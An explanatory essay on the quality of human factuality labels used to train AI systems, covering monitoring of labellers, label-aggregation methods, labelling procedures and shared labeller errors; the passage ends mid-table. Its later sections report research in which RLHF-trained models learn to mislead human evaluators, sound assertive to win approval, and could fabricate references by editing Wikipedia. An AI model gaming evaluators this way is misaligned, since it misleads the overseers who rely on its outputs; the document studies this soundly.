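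They tested the idea on 90 people recruited online, who each picked the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were gold items. Half of the participants saw these in their ordinary form, and the other half saw them with an added sentence that told them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other seven items, both gold items right | Accuracy on the other seven items, at least one gold item wrong | Difference |
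|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold items in ordinary form are better at identifying good labellers. The evidence for this is weak, because with 45 people in each half and seven items per person, the 4-point advantage has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many participants passed. The 11-point difference is more convincing and suggests that even two gold items contain some information about the rest of a person's work.

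However, the researchers had also chosen the other seven items for their clear answers, so that they could score them. The experiment therefore shows that people who get easy items right tend to get other easy items right, but not that gold items predict accuracy on difficult ones.

Items with certain answers test whether labellers are careful on easy cases, but much of the value of factuality labels comes from hard ones. Nearly any attentive person can see that an answer contradicts its own reference about the date of a treaty, but only some will notice that a claim about ibuprofen ignores a dangerous interaction. A pharmacist and a careful layperson could both score 98% on items like the first, and the organiser would learn nothing about which of them to trust with items like the second.

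Choosing gold items by a reward model's confidence could make this worse. As with filtering training data by confidence, nearly all the selected pairs could test fluency, so a labeller who never checked a fact could still score well.

Organisers can make harder gold items by planting errors in true claims, as Huang and colleagues did. These items test skill as well as care, but someone has to write plausible errors and confirm that the original claims were true. Even a careful labeller may miss such an error, so the organiser again needs many items to tell careless labellers from unskilled ones.

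### Estimating accuracy without a reference

If at least three people label the same items, an organiser can estimate how accurate each of them is without knowing any of the answers. Suppose Dina and Emil agree on 77% of claims, Dina and Fay on 68%, and Emil and Fay on 62%. By the agreement formula, doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two people's values of 2a − 1. The three products are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Dina and dividing by the third leaves the square of her own value:

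0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81

Her value is therefore 0.9, so she is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Emil and 70% for Fay. Two people would not be enough, because you cannot tell from a single agreement rate which of them makes more mistakes.

The standard method of this kind is *Dawid–Skene estimation*, which two statisticians, Dawid and Skene, published in 1979. It handles any number of labellers and gives each of them a separate error rate for each true label. Someone who rarely rejects a true claim may still let many false ones through, and a single accuracy figure would hide this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps, which the program repeats until the estimates settle:

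1. **Estimate the answers.** For every item, combine the labels, giving more weight to people with lower estimated error rates. Suppose Dina calls a claim true and two people who are each right 75% of the time call it false. If true and false claims are equally common, the claim is true with probability 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 / (0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.75), or 68%. Dina outweighs the other two.
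2. **Estimate the labellers.** Compare each person's labels with these probable answers and update the error rates.

The separate error rates can make a large difference. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 labellers, two of whom were usually wrong on purpose. All 12 were better at recognising one label than the other. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the right answers and a majority vote 79.4%. Weighting each vote by a single reliability score did no better than the majority vote. In a version with no hostile labellers, where both labels were equally easy to recognise, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points.

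A related method, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is, which helps monitors avoid blaming labellers who happened to receive hard items.

These methods need several labels per item, which multiplies the cost, though an organiser could apply the methods to a common set such as WebGPT's. They also need labellers whose errors are independent. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that, when there are two possible labels, the labels alone are enough if at least three people do better than chance and, for a given true answer, one person's error does not make another's more likely.

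This condition fails when labellers believe the same myths. Suppose four laypeople label 80% of the medical claims correctly and all make the same mistakes on the other 20%, while a pharmacist labels every claim correctly. Because the laypeople always agree with each other, the estimation will converge on an accuracy of 100% for them and 80% for the pharmacist. An organiser who trusted these estimates would drop the only labeller who got every claim right.

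Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, call this kind of estimation a popularity contest for labels. It works when popular labels are usually right, and it has often ranked among the best methods in comparisons. But when labellers share a bias, combining their labels can amplify it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and instructions. Dawid–Skene treats those two judges' matching votes as independent evidence and picks the wrong label, even when it starts from each judge's correct error rates.

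Gold items can correct this if they cover the mistakes that labellers share. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how well models understand video and sound, fixed the answers to a trusted set of items in advance and started from each labeller's mistakes on that set. Those answers came from five independent labels per item, which would not help against a myth that all five people believed.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that every item has one right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a test on conversations rated for safety, in which the method treated legitimate minority views as incompetence. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a study by Kapania and colleagues which found that practitioners who organise labelling also could not distinguish minority opinions from failures to follow the instructions. Most factual claims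 do have one right answer, but the question of whether a source is reliable enough may not.

### What poor monitoring does to the labels

Suppose a project has 50 labellers, five of whom guess on 30% of the tasks, and everyone completes 100 shared tasks. If careful labellers and the reference are both right 95% of the time, the organiser will flag nearly all of the guessers and about two careful people. If both are right only 84% of the time, the organiser will still flag about two careful people but will miss about three of the five guessers.

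The guessers who stay do fairly little direct damage to training. Guessing on 30% of tasks raises a labeller's flip rate from 16% to 26%. If one such labeller supplies a tenth of the labels, the dataset's flip rate rises to 17%, and the developer needs about 6% more labels to compensate. The greater risk is that other labellers notice that carelessness has no consequences. If half of them guessed this often, the developer would need 38% more labels.

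Label noise also makes feedback to labellers less reliable. When a labeller and an equally accurate researcher disagree, either is equally likely to be wrong. At WebGPT's estimated accuracies, nearly half of all corrections based only on the disagreement would be wrong. With a reference that is right 95% of the time, 78% of the corrections would be right. Discussing the reasons behind the labels should work better, since the researcher can also discover their own mistakes.

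Barrett and Sherman (2019), in *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics*, describe a project where feedback seems to have worked. Five labellers with legal experience scored how closely pairs of sentences from legal texts matched in meaning. Only one person labelled each of the 35,136 pairs in the main dataset, but twice a week several people labelled the same set of 60 to 150 pairs. Experienced attorneys reviewed every disagreement in these sets and advised the labellers individually. Agreement became steadier over the three months.

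The labellers had reached high agreement on 500 practice pairs before the main work began, so a trial period alone would not have shown that they could improve. Barrett and Sherman credit the attorneys' feedback for the improvement, though they kept no record of the conversations and had no comparison group without feedback. Two attorneys had already reduced noise by testing and revising the instructions in five rounds, until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.889. The later disagreements were therefore few enough for experts to review, and more likely to indicate a mistake.

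Pay is the other way to influence labellers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare two contracts for a company that cannot directly observe how careful its labellers are. One pays a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a test. The other is linear, with pay rising a little for each passed check. They measure how far each contract falls short of the result the company would get if it could observe care exactly.

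With four times as many checks, the shortfall of the linear contract drops to about a quarter of its earlier size, but that of the bonus drops only to a little under half. The bonus gains less from the extra checks because labellers can choose how careful to be. Once careful labellers are almost certain to pass, they can save effort by working only slightly above the pass mark. The 2025 paper on gold items extends this result to a much wider range of tests. It also notes that the bonus has an advantage, because a strict pass mark gives the company clearer control over how careful labellers will be.

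Noise weakens both contracts because each check gives less information about whether the labeller took care. By the formula in *How Humans Help LLMs*, if labellers take care on 95% of tasks, the company needs about six times as many checks at 84% accuracy as at 95% to create the same incentive. These results are mathematical and assume that the company knows how much labellers dislike effort, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

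Paying labellers for agreeing with each other also gives them a reason to guess what the majority will say. Suppose a labeller knows that a popular belief is false, and that 70% of colleagues hold it. The honest label will match a colleague's 30% of the time, and the popular one 70% of the time. When labellers guess the majority answer, agreement rates rise and the project looks less noisy, but only because labellers are making the same errors instead of random ones.

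Dropping labellers for disagreeing has the same effect more slowly. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) points out that when several answers are valid, it can be hard to tell whether a labeller has worked in good faith. An organiser who treats all disagreement as bad faith will gradually select labellers who think alike.

### Rating work in 2025 and 2026

Recent reporting on rating work describes conditions that would make even conscientious labellers less accurate. Most of it relies on accounts from a few workers, often anonymous, so it shows that these conditions exist but not how common they are.

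Labellers often complain about time limits. One told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* retells interviews from The Guardian in which workers described vague instructions, minimal training and unrealistic deadlines. The SlashGear writer had done similar work and also found the time too short. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the problems.

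A short deadline makes the labels less accurate and careless labellers harder to detect, because careful labellers also make more mistakes when rushed. If it lowers careful labellers' accuracy from 95% to 84%, finding the 30% guesser takes 126 checks instead of 47, even if the organisers took their time over the reference.

Some labellers have also had to judge answers outside their expertise. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that contractors who rated Google's chatbot could no longer skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. They instead had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The notes could help monitoring by separating ignorance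 from carelessness, but only if whoever uses the ratings also reads the notes.

The newest problem is labellers who use AI to do their rating. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers had been fired for this. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 people, and one worker said colleagues used AI all the time. Futurism reports that Mercor, which supplies such workers, requires them to install time-tracking software and has caught some using AI to rate AI outputs. Another worker, who had trained models for several firms, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

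The usual checks are poorly suited to finding labellers who copy a chatbot's verdicts. Such a labeller will probably pass easy gold items and repeat most labels on repeated items. Two labellers who use the same chatbot will also agree with each other, including on its mistakes. The reviewers in the 404 Media story therefore looked for other signs, such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. There is no phrasing to examine, however, when the whole task is to click on the more accurate of two answers. The reviewers' instructions banned AI detectors as unreliable and told them not to explain their suspicions, because labellers could then hide their use of AI more easily. This is a reasonable defence against cheating, but it means that an honest labeller who falls under suspicion is not told why.

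## Procedures that different labellers apply in the same way

Monitoring can remove careless labellers, but careful ones will still disagree if the instructions leave the question open. Hilton set three requirements for a procedure that scores factual accuracy:

- People must be able to carry it out.
- It must be as unambiguous as possible. Different people should reach the same score, except perhaps for a few judgment calls that no rule can remove.
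- Optimising the score must lead to good outcomes. Where accuracy matters, choosing high-scoring text should do more good than choosing by some other procedure.

Outcomes here include the effects of people knowing about the procedure, since readers may trust a text more if they understand and endorse how labellers scored it.

These requirements are hard to meet together. Counting the references in an answer is easy and unambiguous, but a model trained on that score would learn to add more references. Specialists who spent a week researching every claim under shared rules would produce a much better score, but this would be too expensive for thousands of answers. One expert's honest overall opinion is quick to get and often sensible, but another expert may well disagree.

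Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a case in which labelling rules were clear but not useful. Researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were and focused on getting their labellers to agree. The labellers did agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

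### WebGPT's seven steps

Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT's labellers a seven-step procedure. In an invented example, a labeller has to compare two answers to the question "Why do onions make you cry?"

Answer A reads: "Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates your eyes [1]. Chilling the onion first reduces the tears [2], and so does a sharp knife. Onions are related to garlic." Reference 1 is a quote from a university chemistry page, and reference 2 is a quote from a kitchen equipment shop's blog. Answer B is just A's first sentence, with the same reference.

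1. **Check the question.** The labeller flags questions that make no sense or that the system should not answer. This one is fine. (Nakano and colleagues dropped the flags late in the project because they felt labellers were overusing them.)
2. **Read answer A** and its references.
3. **Rate the sources.** The labeller trusts the chemistry page but not the shop's blog.
4. **Mark each claim for support and relevance.** The claim about the gas is supported and relevant. The claim about chilling has only weak support. The claim about the knife has no reference, so it is unsupported unless it counts as common knowledge. The claim about garlic is common knowledge, but irrelevant.
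5. **Repeat for answer B.** Its only claim is supported and relevant.
6. **Compare the answers on separate qualities**, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". B contains less unsupported and less irrelevant information. A is more useful if its tips are sound. Both are coherent.
7. **Give an overall rating.** The instructions make unsupported information the most important consideration, so the labeller chooses B.

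Another labeller might trust the shop about chilling and regard the point about sharp knives as something every cook knows. This labeller would find nothing unsupported in answer A. Since both answers deal with the core question, the labeller would next compare their additional helpful information and prefer A. Both labellers followed the instructions, but two small differences of judgment in steps 3 and 4 reversed the final label.

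Nakano and colleagues' labellers took about ten minutes on average to make a comparison. Most of them had at least an undergraduate degree, and they had a video and a detailed instruction document to learn from. Nakano and colleagues knew the conventional advice that labelling tasks should be quick and repeatable. They considered breaking this task into much simpler ones a promising direction, but did not think it would be straightforward.

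### Asking whether a claim is supported

The most important decision in this procedure was to ask labellers whether a claim is supported rather than whether it is true, so they did not have to do their own research. Finding out whether chilling an onion reduces tears could take an afternoon and some knowledge of chemistry, but checking whether the quoted passage supports the claim takes a minute. Nakano and colleagues argued that this makes the labels more accurate and less noisy, because it is easier to write unambiguous instructions for checking a claim against sources than for establishing the truth of an arbitrary claim. They said that it improves agreement but did not measure by how much. Even with references, labellers found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations.

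The claim that a sharp knife reduces tears when chopping onions may well be true, but it fails a check for support if nobody has cited a source for it. A supported claim can be false because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the cited source may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively. A model can also learn to pick references that labellers will find convincing.

Asking whether a claim is supported leaves the labeller with smaller decisions than asking whether it is true, but the labeller still has to decide which sources to trust and what counts as common knowledge. A passage saying that chilling "may help" gives only partial support to a claim that chilling "reduces the tears", and the labeller has to decide how to treat that. The labeller also has to weigh one unsupported tip against two useful ones.

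### Dunn's tests of source rules

Dunn had found WebGPT's instructions ambiguous. He thought common sense and common knowledge varied too much between people, and were too often wrong, to count as support, so his own procedures relied entirely on sources. He based them on guides for fact-checkers and reference librarians, Wikipedia's guidelines and interviews with librarians. Under such rules, a major news organisation is a credible source for current events but a weaker one for science, where a labeller should look for a specialised encyclopaedia or a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies).

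He tried four versions, and found false claims that passed each of them:

- one reputable source
- one source that meets a stricter standard of reputability
- several reputable sources
- several reputable sources, plus another that the labeller has to find

The last version let through the claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition. Dunn found direct or indirect support for this claim in a reference dictionary of the unexplained, a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics at respectable institutions. The labeller's own search was a poor safeguard. Dunn suspected that believers use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, so a search for it finds mostly believers' work. The scientific literature did not settle the matter either, because some meta-analyses report small positive effects.

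Dunn counted a source as supporting a claim whenever someone could reasonably read it that way, since a labeller new to the subject might do so. Labellers might have rejected this claim under a rule that the source must support every word, including "conclusively". But they would then have to decide how closely a paraphrase must match its source, and they would reject more true claims.

Dunn accepted that drawback because he mainly wanted to keep false claims from passing. Despite the failure, he recommended the strictest version for evaluating current models. But he did not have a group of labellers apply his procedures, so his tests don't show how well people would agree. He also noted that the right standard depends on the use. Any false information might be unacceptable in a medical system, while some could be acceptable in a system that recommends films.

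### Judging clauses and marking errors

Labellers can judge an answer piece by piece instead of giving it one overall rating. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. Three people rated each summary as a whole for faithfulness to the original text. Three people also judged every clause as faithful or not, and the share of faithful clauses became the score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between labellers averaged 14.0 points for overall ratings and 7.8 for clause-based scores. The drop was larger for the stories, from 18.5 to 6.8.

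If the labellers' errors are independent, the average of about three overall ratings is as steady as one score based on clauses, so judging clauses is worthwhile if it takes less than about three times as long as an overall rating. Krishna and colleagues also found that labellers could judge a random half of the clauses and still rank the summaries in nearly the same order, although the scores varied more between labellers.

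Part of this gain comes from averaging. If a labeller misjudges one clause in ten at random, the score for a 20-clause summary will have a standard deviation of only about 7 points, but a tenth of the individual verdicts will still be wrong. Those errors matter if each verdict becomes a reward for a single sentence. The overall ratings of the stories also came from an earlier project, so differences between the two groups of labellers may explain some of the improvement on stories.

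Every clause counted equally, however serious the error. Labellers can also disagree about how to split a text into clauses. Huang and colleagues avoided this by judging whole sentences and failing a sentence if any part was contradicted or inconclusive. The rule is clear, but the label doesn't show how much of the sentence was wrong.

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had labellers mark only the errors in computer-written reports of basketball games, which averaged 289 words. For each error, the labeller marked the words, wrote a correction and chose a type: a wrong number, a wrong name, another wrong word, a misleading context, a statement that nobody could reasonably check, or something else. Three people marked each report, and the researchers combined the three sets of labels by majority vote.

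The three labellers found 418 errors in 21 reports. Fleiss' kappa for the type of error was 0.79, after Thomson and Reiter had corrected labels that broke the guidelines. All three labellers agreed on 67% of the wrong numbers and 71% of the wrong names, but on only 36% of the other wrong words. Most disagreements arose because one labeller had not marked an error that the other two had, usually through oversight. By Thomson and Reiter's counts, labellers left about 9% of errors unmarked. The true rate is probably higher, because errors that two or three labellers missed were not counted.

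Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. Suppose a report gives Lou Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds, but these are Solomon Hill's figures. Either the name is wrong or both numbers are. Labellers had to choose the correction with the fewest errors, so they would mark the name. Other ambiguities were harder to remove, such as "frontcourt", which some people use for two players and others for three. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary but dropped it because it complicated the task and people who thought they already knew a word might not look it up.

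Unlike WebGPT's labellers, these labellers judged whether statements were true. If the program had no information about a team's next opponent but happened to name the right one, the statement counted as correct. Thomson and Reiter thought this was closer to what users want. It is practical for basketball because fans know where to find the public records that settle most questions. As a training reward, however, it would reinforce lucky guesses, which a rule requiring support would penalise.

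Marking a 300-word report cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. Of the 18 people who attempted the screening test, ten made no effort and only four passed, by finding at least 70% of the known errors in a sample text. Thomson and Reiter intended the method as a standard for checking cheaper ones, and using it to label thousands of answers would be expensive.

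### Detailed rules and well-chosen examples

A short definition may do little to make labellers agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
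| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In an experiment on labelling hate speech, people given only a definition agreed no more often than people giving their personal opinions. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factuality labels. But "backed by a reliable source" is also just a short definition of "supported", and labellers may need detailed rules about sources to apply it in the same way.

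Labellers can also judge one rule at a time, as Sparrow's did, or record which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that this information is not normally recorded, and describes a method in which labellers report the relevant guidelines along with the label. In the onion example, one labeller might cite a rule against relying on shops for cooking advice. The organiser could then see whether the other labeller had overlooked the rule or read it differently. However, a labeller may choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

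Changing the rating format alone seems to help much less. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had a weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones, of 0.48 when scoring each answer separately and 0.43 when comparing two. These results do not support the common claim that comparing answers is easier. Pooling the labels from both formats also barely changed agreement. The disputed pairs changed with the format, so a developer who switches formats may be replacing one set of ambiguities with another.

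It is hard to write detailed rules without knowing which cases will cause trouble, so Pradhan and colleagues had labellers look for ambiguous cases before the main work began. The task was to say whether an image contained a dog, and the labellers searched the web for images that the instructions did not clearly classify. One submitted a Chihuahua as a "toy dog", a term for small breeds that was new to the researchers. Another submitted a photograph of the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. The researchers decided which kinds of image should count and added these decisions to the instructions.

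Across six versions of the task, labellers were right 72% of the time without examples, 78% with randomly chosen examples and 89% when the instructions listed the ambiguous categories and how to label them. On two versions with randomly chosen examples, the majority of nine labellers was usually wrong about the ambiguous images. Better instructions corrected this systematic error, which more labels would not have done. In one version, labellers told to exclude robot dogs also correctly excluded stuffed toys, which the instructions did not mention.

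The improvement was smaller for wolves and foxes, which some people could not reliably tell from dogs. Clear instructions can settle whether a wolf counts as a dog, but labellers still have to be able to recognise a wolf. Similarly, instructions probably can't give labellers the expertise needed to check some facts.

### Experts and revisable labels

The experts in the DeepFact study, who were PhD students, were often wrong about difficult claims when they worked alone. The usual remedy is to have several experts judge each claim and settle their differences. Huang and colleagues considered this impractical for long research reports because so few people are qualified to judge the same claims.

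Every label in the test set DeepFact-Bench is open to challenge and comes with a written justification. A challenger who disagrees must submit a different verdict with evidence, and an expert decides which case is stronger. If the challenge succeeds, the new verdict and its justification replace the old ones. In this project, the challengers were AI fact-checkers.

Deciding between two written cases is easier than investigating a claim from scratch. In the first round of challenges, the expert changed to the right answer 80% of the time when only the challenger had been right, and kept the right answer 83% of the time when only the expert had been right. On the 11% of claims where both had been wrong, the expert never reached the right answer. Two more rounds raised accuracy from about 80% to the final 90.9%, as stronger challengers found evidence that earlier ones had missed.

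Building the set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. On the test claims, the original labelling took about two thirds of the experts' time, and each later round took less because fewer claims were in dispute. Reviewing only some of the disputes could save more time. In a simulation where experts reviewed a random three quarters of them, final accuracy was 89.5%.

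This approach suits test sets and gold items better than most training labels, which a developer might use only once. It also risks letting labels drift towards whatever the challengers and reviewers find persuasive. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the set whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

### Disagreement worth keeping

All of these methods treat disagreement as a fault, but Röttger and colleagues argue that whether it is one depends on what the labels are for. A company enforcing a content policy needs everyone to apply the same rules, while a researcher studying what people consider hateful needs labellers to give their own views. If a project doesn't choose between these aims, its labels will neither represent the range of opinion nor follow one standard consistently.

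Kraus and Kroll likewise distinguish noise from *signal*, which is disagreement that reflects real differences in experience or belief. They place tasks on a scale between the two. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Recognising sexist language depends much more on the labeller's background, and a rigid definition may hide what people think. Labelling images falls in between, because the rules can be clear while some pictures remain ambiguous.

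Factuality labels range from matters of clear fact to matters of judgment. A labeller who rejects the claim that Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 is wrong, but well-informed people disagree about whether the treaty caused the Second World War. If 60% of labellers accept that second claim and 40% reject it, forcing them to agree would hide their disagreement, which is a useful warning that the model should not state the claim as settled fact.

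Keeping every label does not solve the problem, because a reward model would predict the same preference from a 60–40 split among historians as from one among careless labellers. One solution is to add a verdict of "contested" and ask labellers whether reliable sources disagree. People with opposite views about the treaty could still give the same answer to that question. WebGPT had the blunter option of stopping its browsing and declining to answer a question by calling it controversial.

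Measuring the range of opinion directly is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this requires dozens or even hundreds of people per item, and cite a study that collected opinions from 641 people on only 15 texts. For most factual claims, it would be better to spend that money on finding out whether the claim is true.

### Who decides contested cases

Even the clearest rules leave some cases for someone to decide. Hilton called the question of who decides them "who to align to", and gave the example that people with different politics often judge politically sensitive statements differently. He expected the question to become important but preferred to work on procedures first, for three reasons. Most statements are not politically sensitive, so better procedures would improve accuracy sooner. Arguing about who should decide has political downsides. And people have to explore the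 possible procedures before they can know which decisions are unavoidable.

This order makes sense for dates and dosages, but writing a procedure already means making some of the contested decisions. Whoever lists the reliable sources partly decides which political claims will count as supported. Röttger and colleagues note that choosing one standard can exclude minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the choice. Written guidelines at least let outsiders see and challenge the standard, which they can't do when each labeller applies a private one.

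Hilton suggested ways to make a procedure acceptable to people who disagree. Organisers could hide political markers so that labellers judge a claim without knowing which side it favours. They could also make the weight given to each kind of evidence adjustable. Two groups could then use the same procedure with different weights, and see whether they disagreed about the evidence itself or only about how much to trust it.

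His main precedent was Wikipedia, whose verifiability rule requires that readers can check material against a reliable published source. An editor's own certainty is not enough. WebGPT's labellers applied much the same idea. Wikipedia's editors still have to decide which sources are reliable, but they argue about this in public and keep a list of past conclusions that they can consult in new disputes.

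Hilton took Wikipedia as evidence that clear rules can significantly increase trust, even though not everyone trusts it. He thought paid labellers could increase trust further, because a developer can pay them to do slow, boring checks, while Wikipedia needs procedures that volunteers will follow and that can withstand vandalism.

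## Errors that labellers agree on

Better instructions and monitoring push labellers towards the same answer. If they all make the same mistake, the labels look clean and the reward model learns the mistake.

### Voting on a shared misconception

Developers who collect several labels for one output have to combine them, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives majority rule as one way to do so. Suppose three labellers are each right 84% of the time, the rough estimate for WebGPT, and make errors independently. All three are right with probability 0.84³, or 0.593, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.84² × 0.16, or 0.339. The majority is therefore right 93% of the time. With five labellers, the majority would be right 97% of the time.

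Suppose the labellers are just as accurate overall, but they all believe the same myths about a tenth of the items. On the other items, they are right 93% of the time and their errors are still independent.

| | All errors independent | Myths shared on a tenth of items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each labeller | 84% | 84% |
| How often two labellers agree | 73% | 89% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 93% | 89% |
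| Best accuracy with any number of labellers | Nearly 100% | 90% |

The labellers who believe the same myths agree with each other much more often, so a developer who looks only at agreement would prefer their labels, even though their majority vote is wrong more often.

Monitoring by agreement would also penalise a labeller who knows the myths are false, like the pharmacist in the earlier example. If this labeller is otherwise like the rest, they are right 94% of the time but agree with each colleague only 79% of the time. A labeller who believed the myths and guessed on a quarter of the tasks would have the same agreement rate, so an 80% agreement cutoff would exclude both.

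### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that many labellers overlook factual errors in confident writing.

The first experiment measured how much factual errors affect an overall rating. One group of online workers checked 900 texts, most of them written by four language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the user's request lowered it much less.

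Some texts were decoys that answered a different request. The labellers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that labellers' first impressions of a text influence their other judgments.

In the second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 texts themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error.

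| Style | Labellers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The labellers thought the assertive texts were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. Even if every error the labellers marked was real, they caught only about half of the errors in the cautious texts and about a tenth of those in the assertive ones.

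The researchers calculated each style's rate from at most about 60 texts, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly due to chance. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

The labellers' agreement would have given little warning. In the first experiment, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. This was the lowest figure for any kind of error, but Hosking and colleagues still considered it good.

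Haste probably explains part of the failure. Labellers were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of texts. Their median rate was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. WebGPT's labellers had references and far more time, so they may well have caught more errors.

Assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. A policy trained on such scores could learn to sound more assertive without becoming more accurate. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning from human ratings, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model, which was not. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in other ways.

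### Selective references and leading questions

References make confident claims easier to check, but they still let labellers share a different error, which is approving answers that leave out contrary evidence. Suppose researchers have run ten trials of turmeric for joint pain, and only two found any benefit. An answer that quotes only those two has reliable sources and genuine quotations that support its claim. Every careful labeller will approve it, because the procedure doesn't include a check for omitted trials.

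Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encouraged this kind of selective citing, and expected more capable models to make it worse. WebGPT could only search and follow links, but they pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If a model stumbled on this trick, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it.

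The researchers saw an early sign of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. To test this, they chose ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote three questions about each. For the myth that Mozart composed "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", the sceptical question was whether he really did, the neutral one was who composed it, and the affirming one was how old he was when he composed it. Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions. The researchers counted an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

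Models of every size tended to answer inaccurately more often when the question took the myth for granted. But the models, especially the larger ones, rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this.

Nakano and colleagues called the result suggestive because they used only 20 questions of each type. The result also doesn't show that the ratings caused the problem, because the team didn't run the test on a model trained without ratings. The problem could have come from GPT-3 or from the demonstrations.

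In a smaller test, Nakano and colleagues asked the imitation model "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. The reward model gave its highest score to an answer saying that there is no typical *American* wedding. The team lists its contractors' viewpoints and its own among the possible causes of this focus on America. Labellers who also assume that the question is about American weddings are unlikely to notice that other cultures are missing.

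### When training rewards mistaken approval

If labellers share a blind spot, training might push a policy towards it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check the labellers' verdicts.

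They trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they used an automatic reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This reward imitated what labellers would approve, since labellers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

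The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. The readers had three minutes to decide and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Labellers' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
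|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
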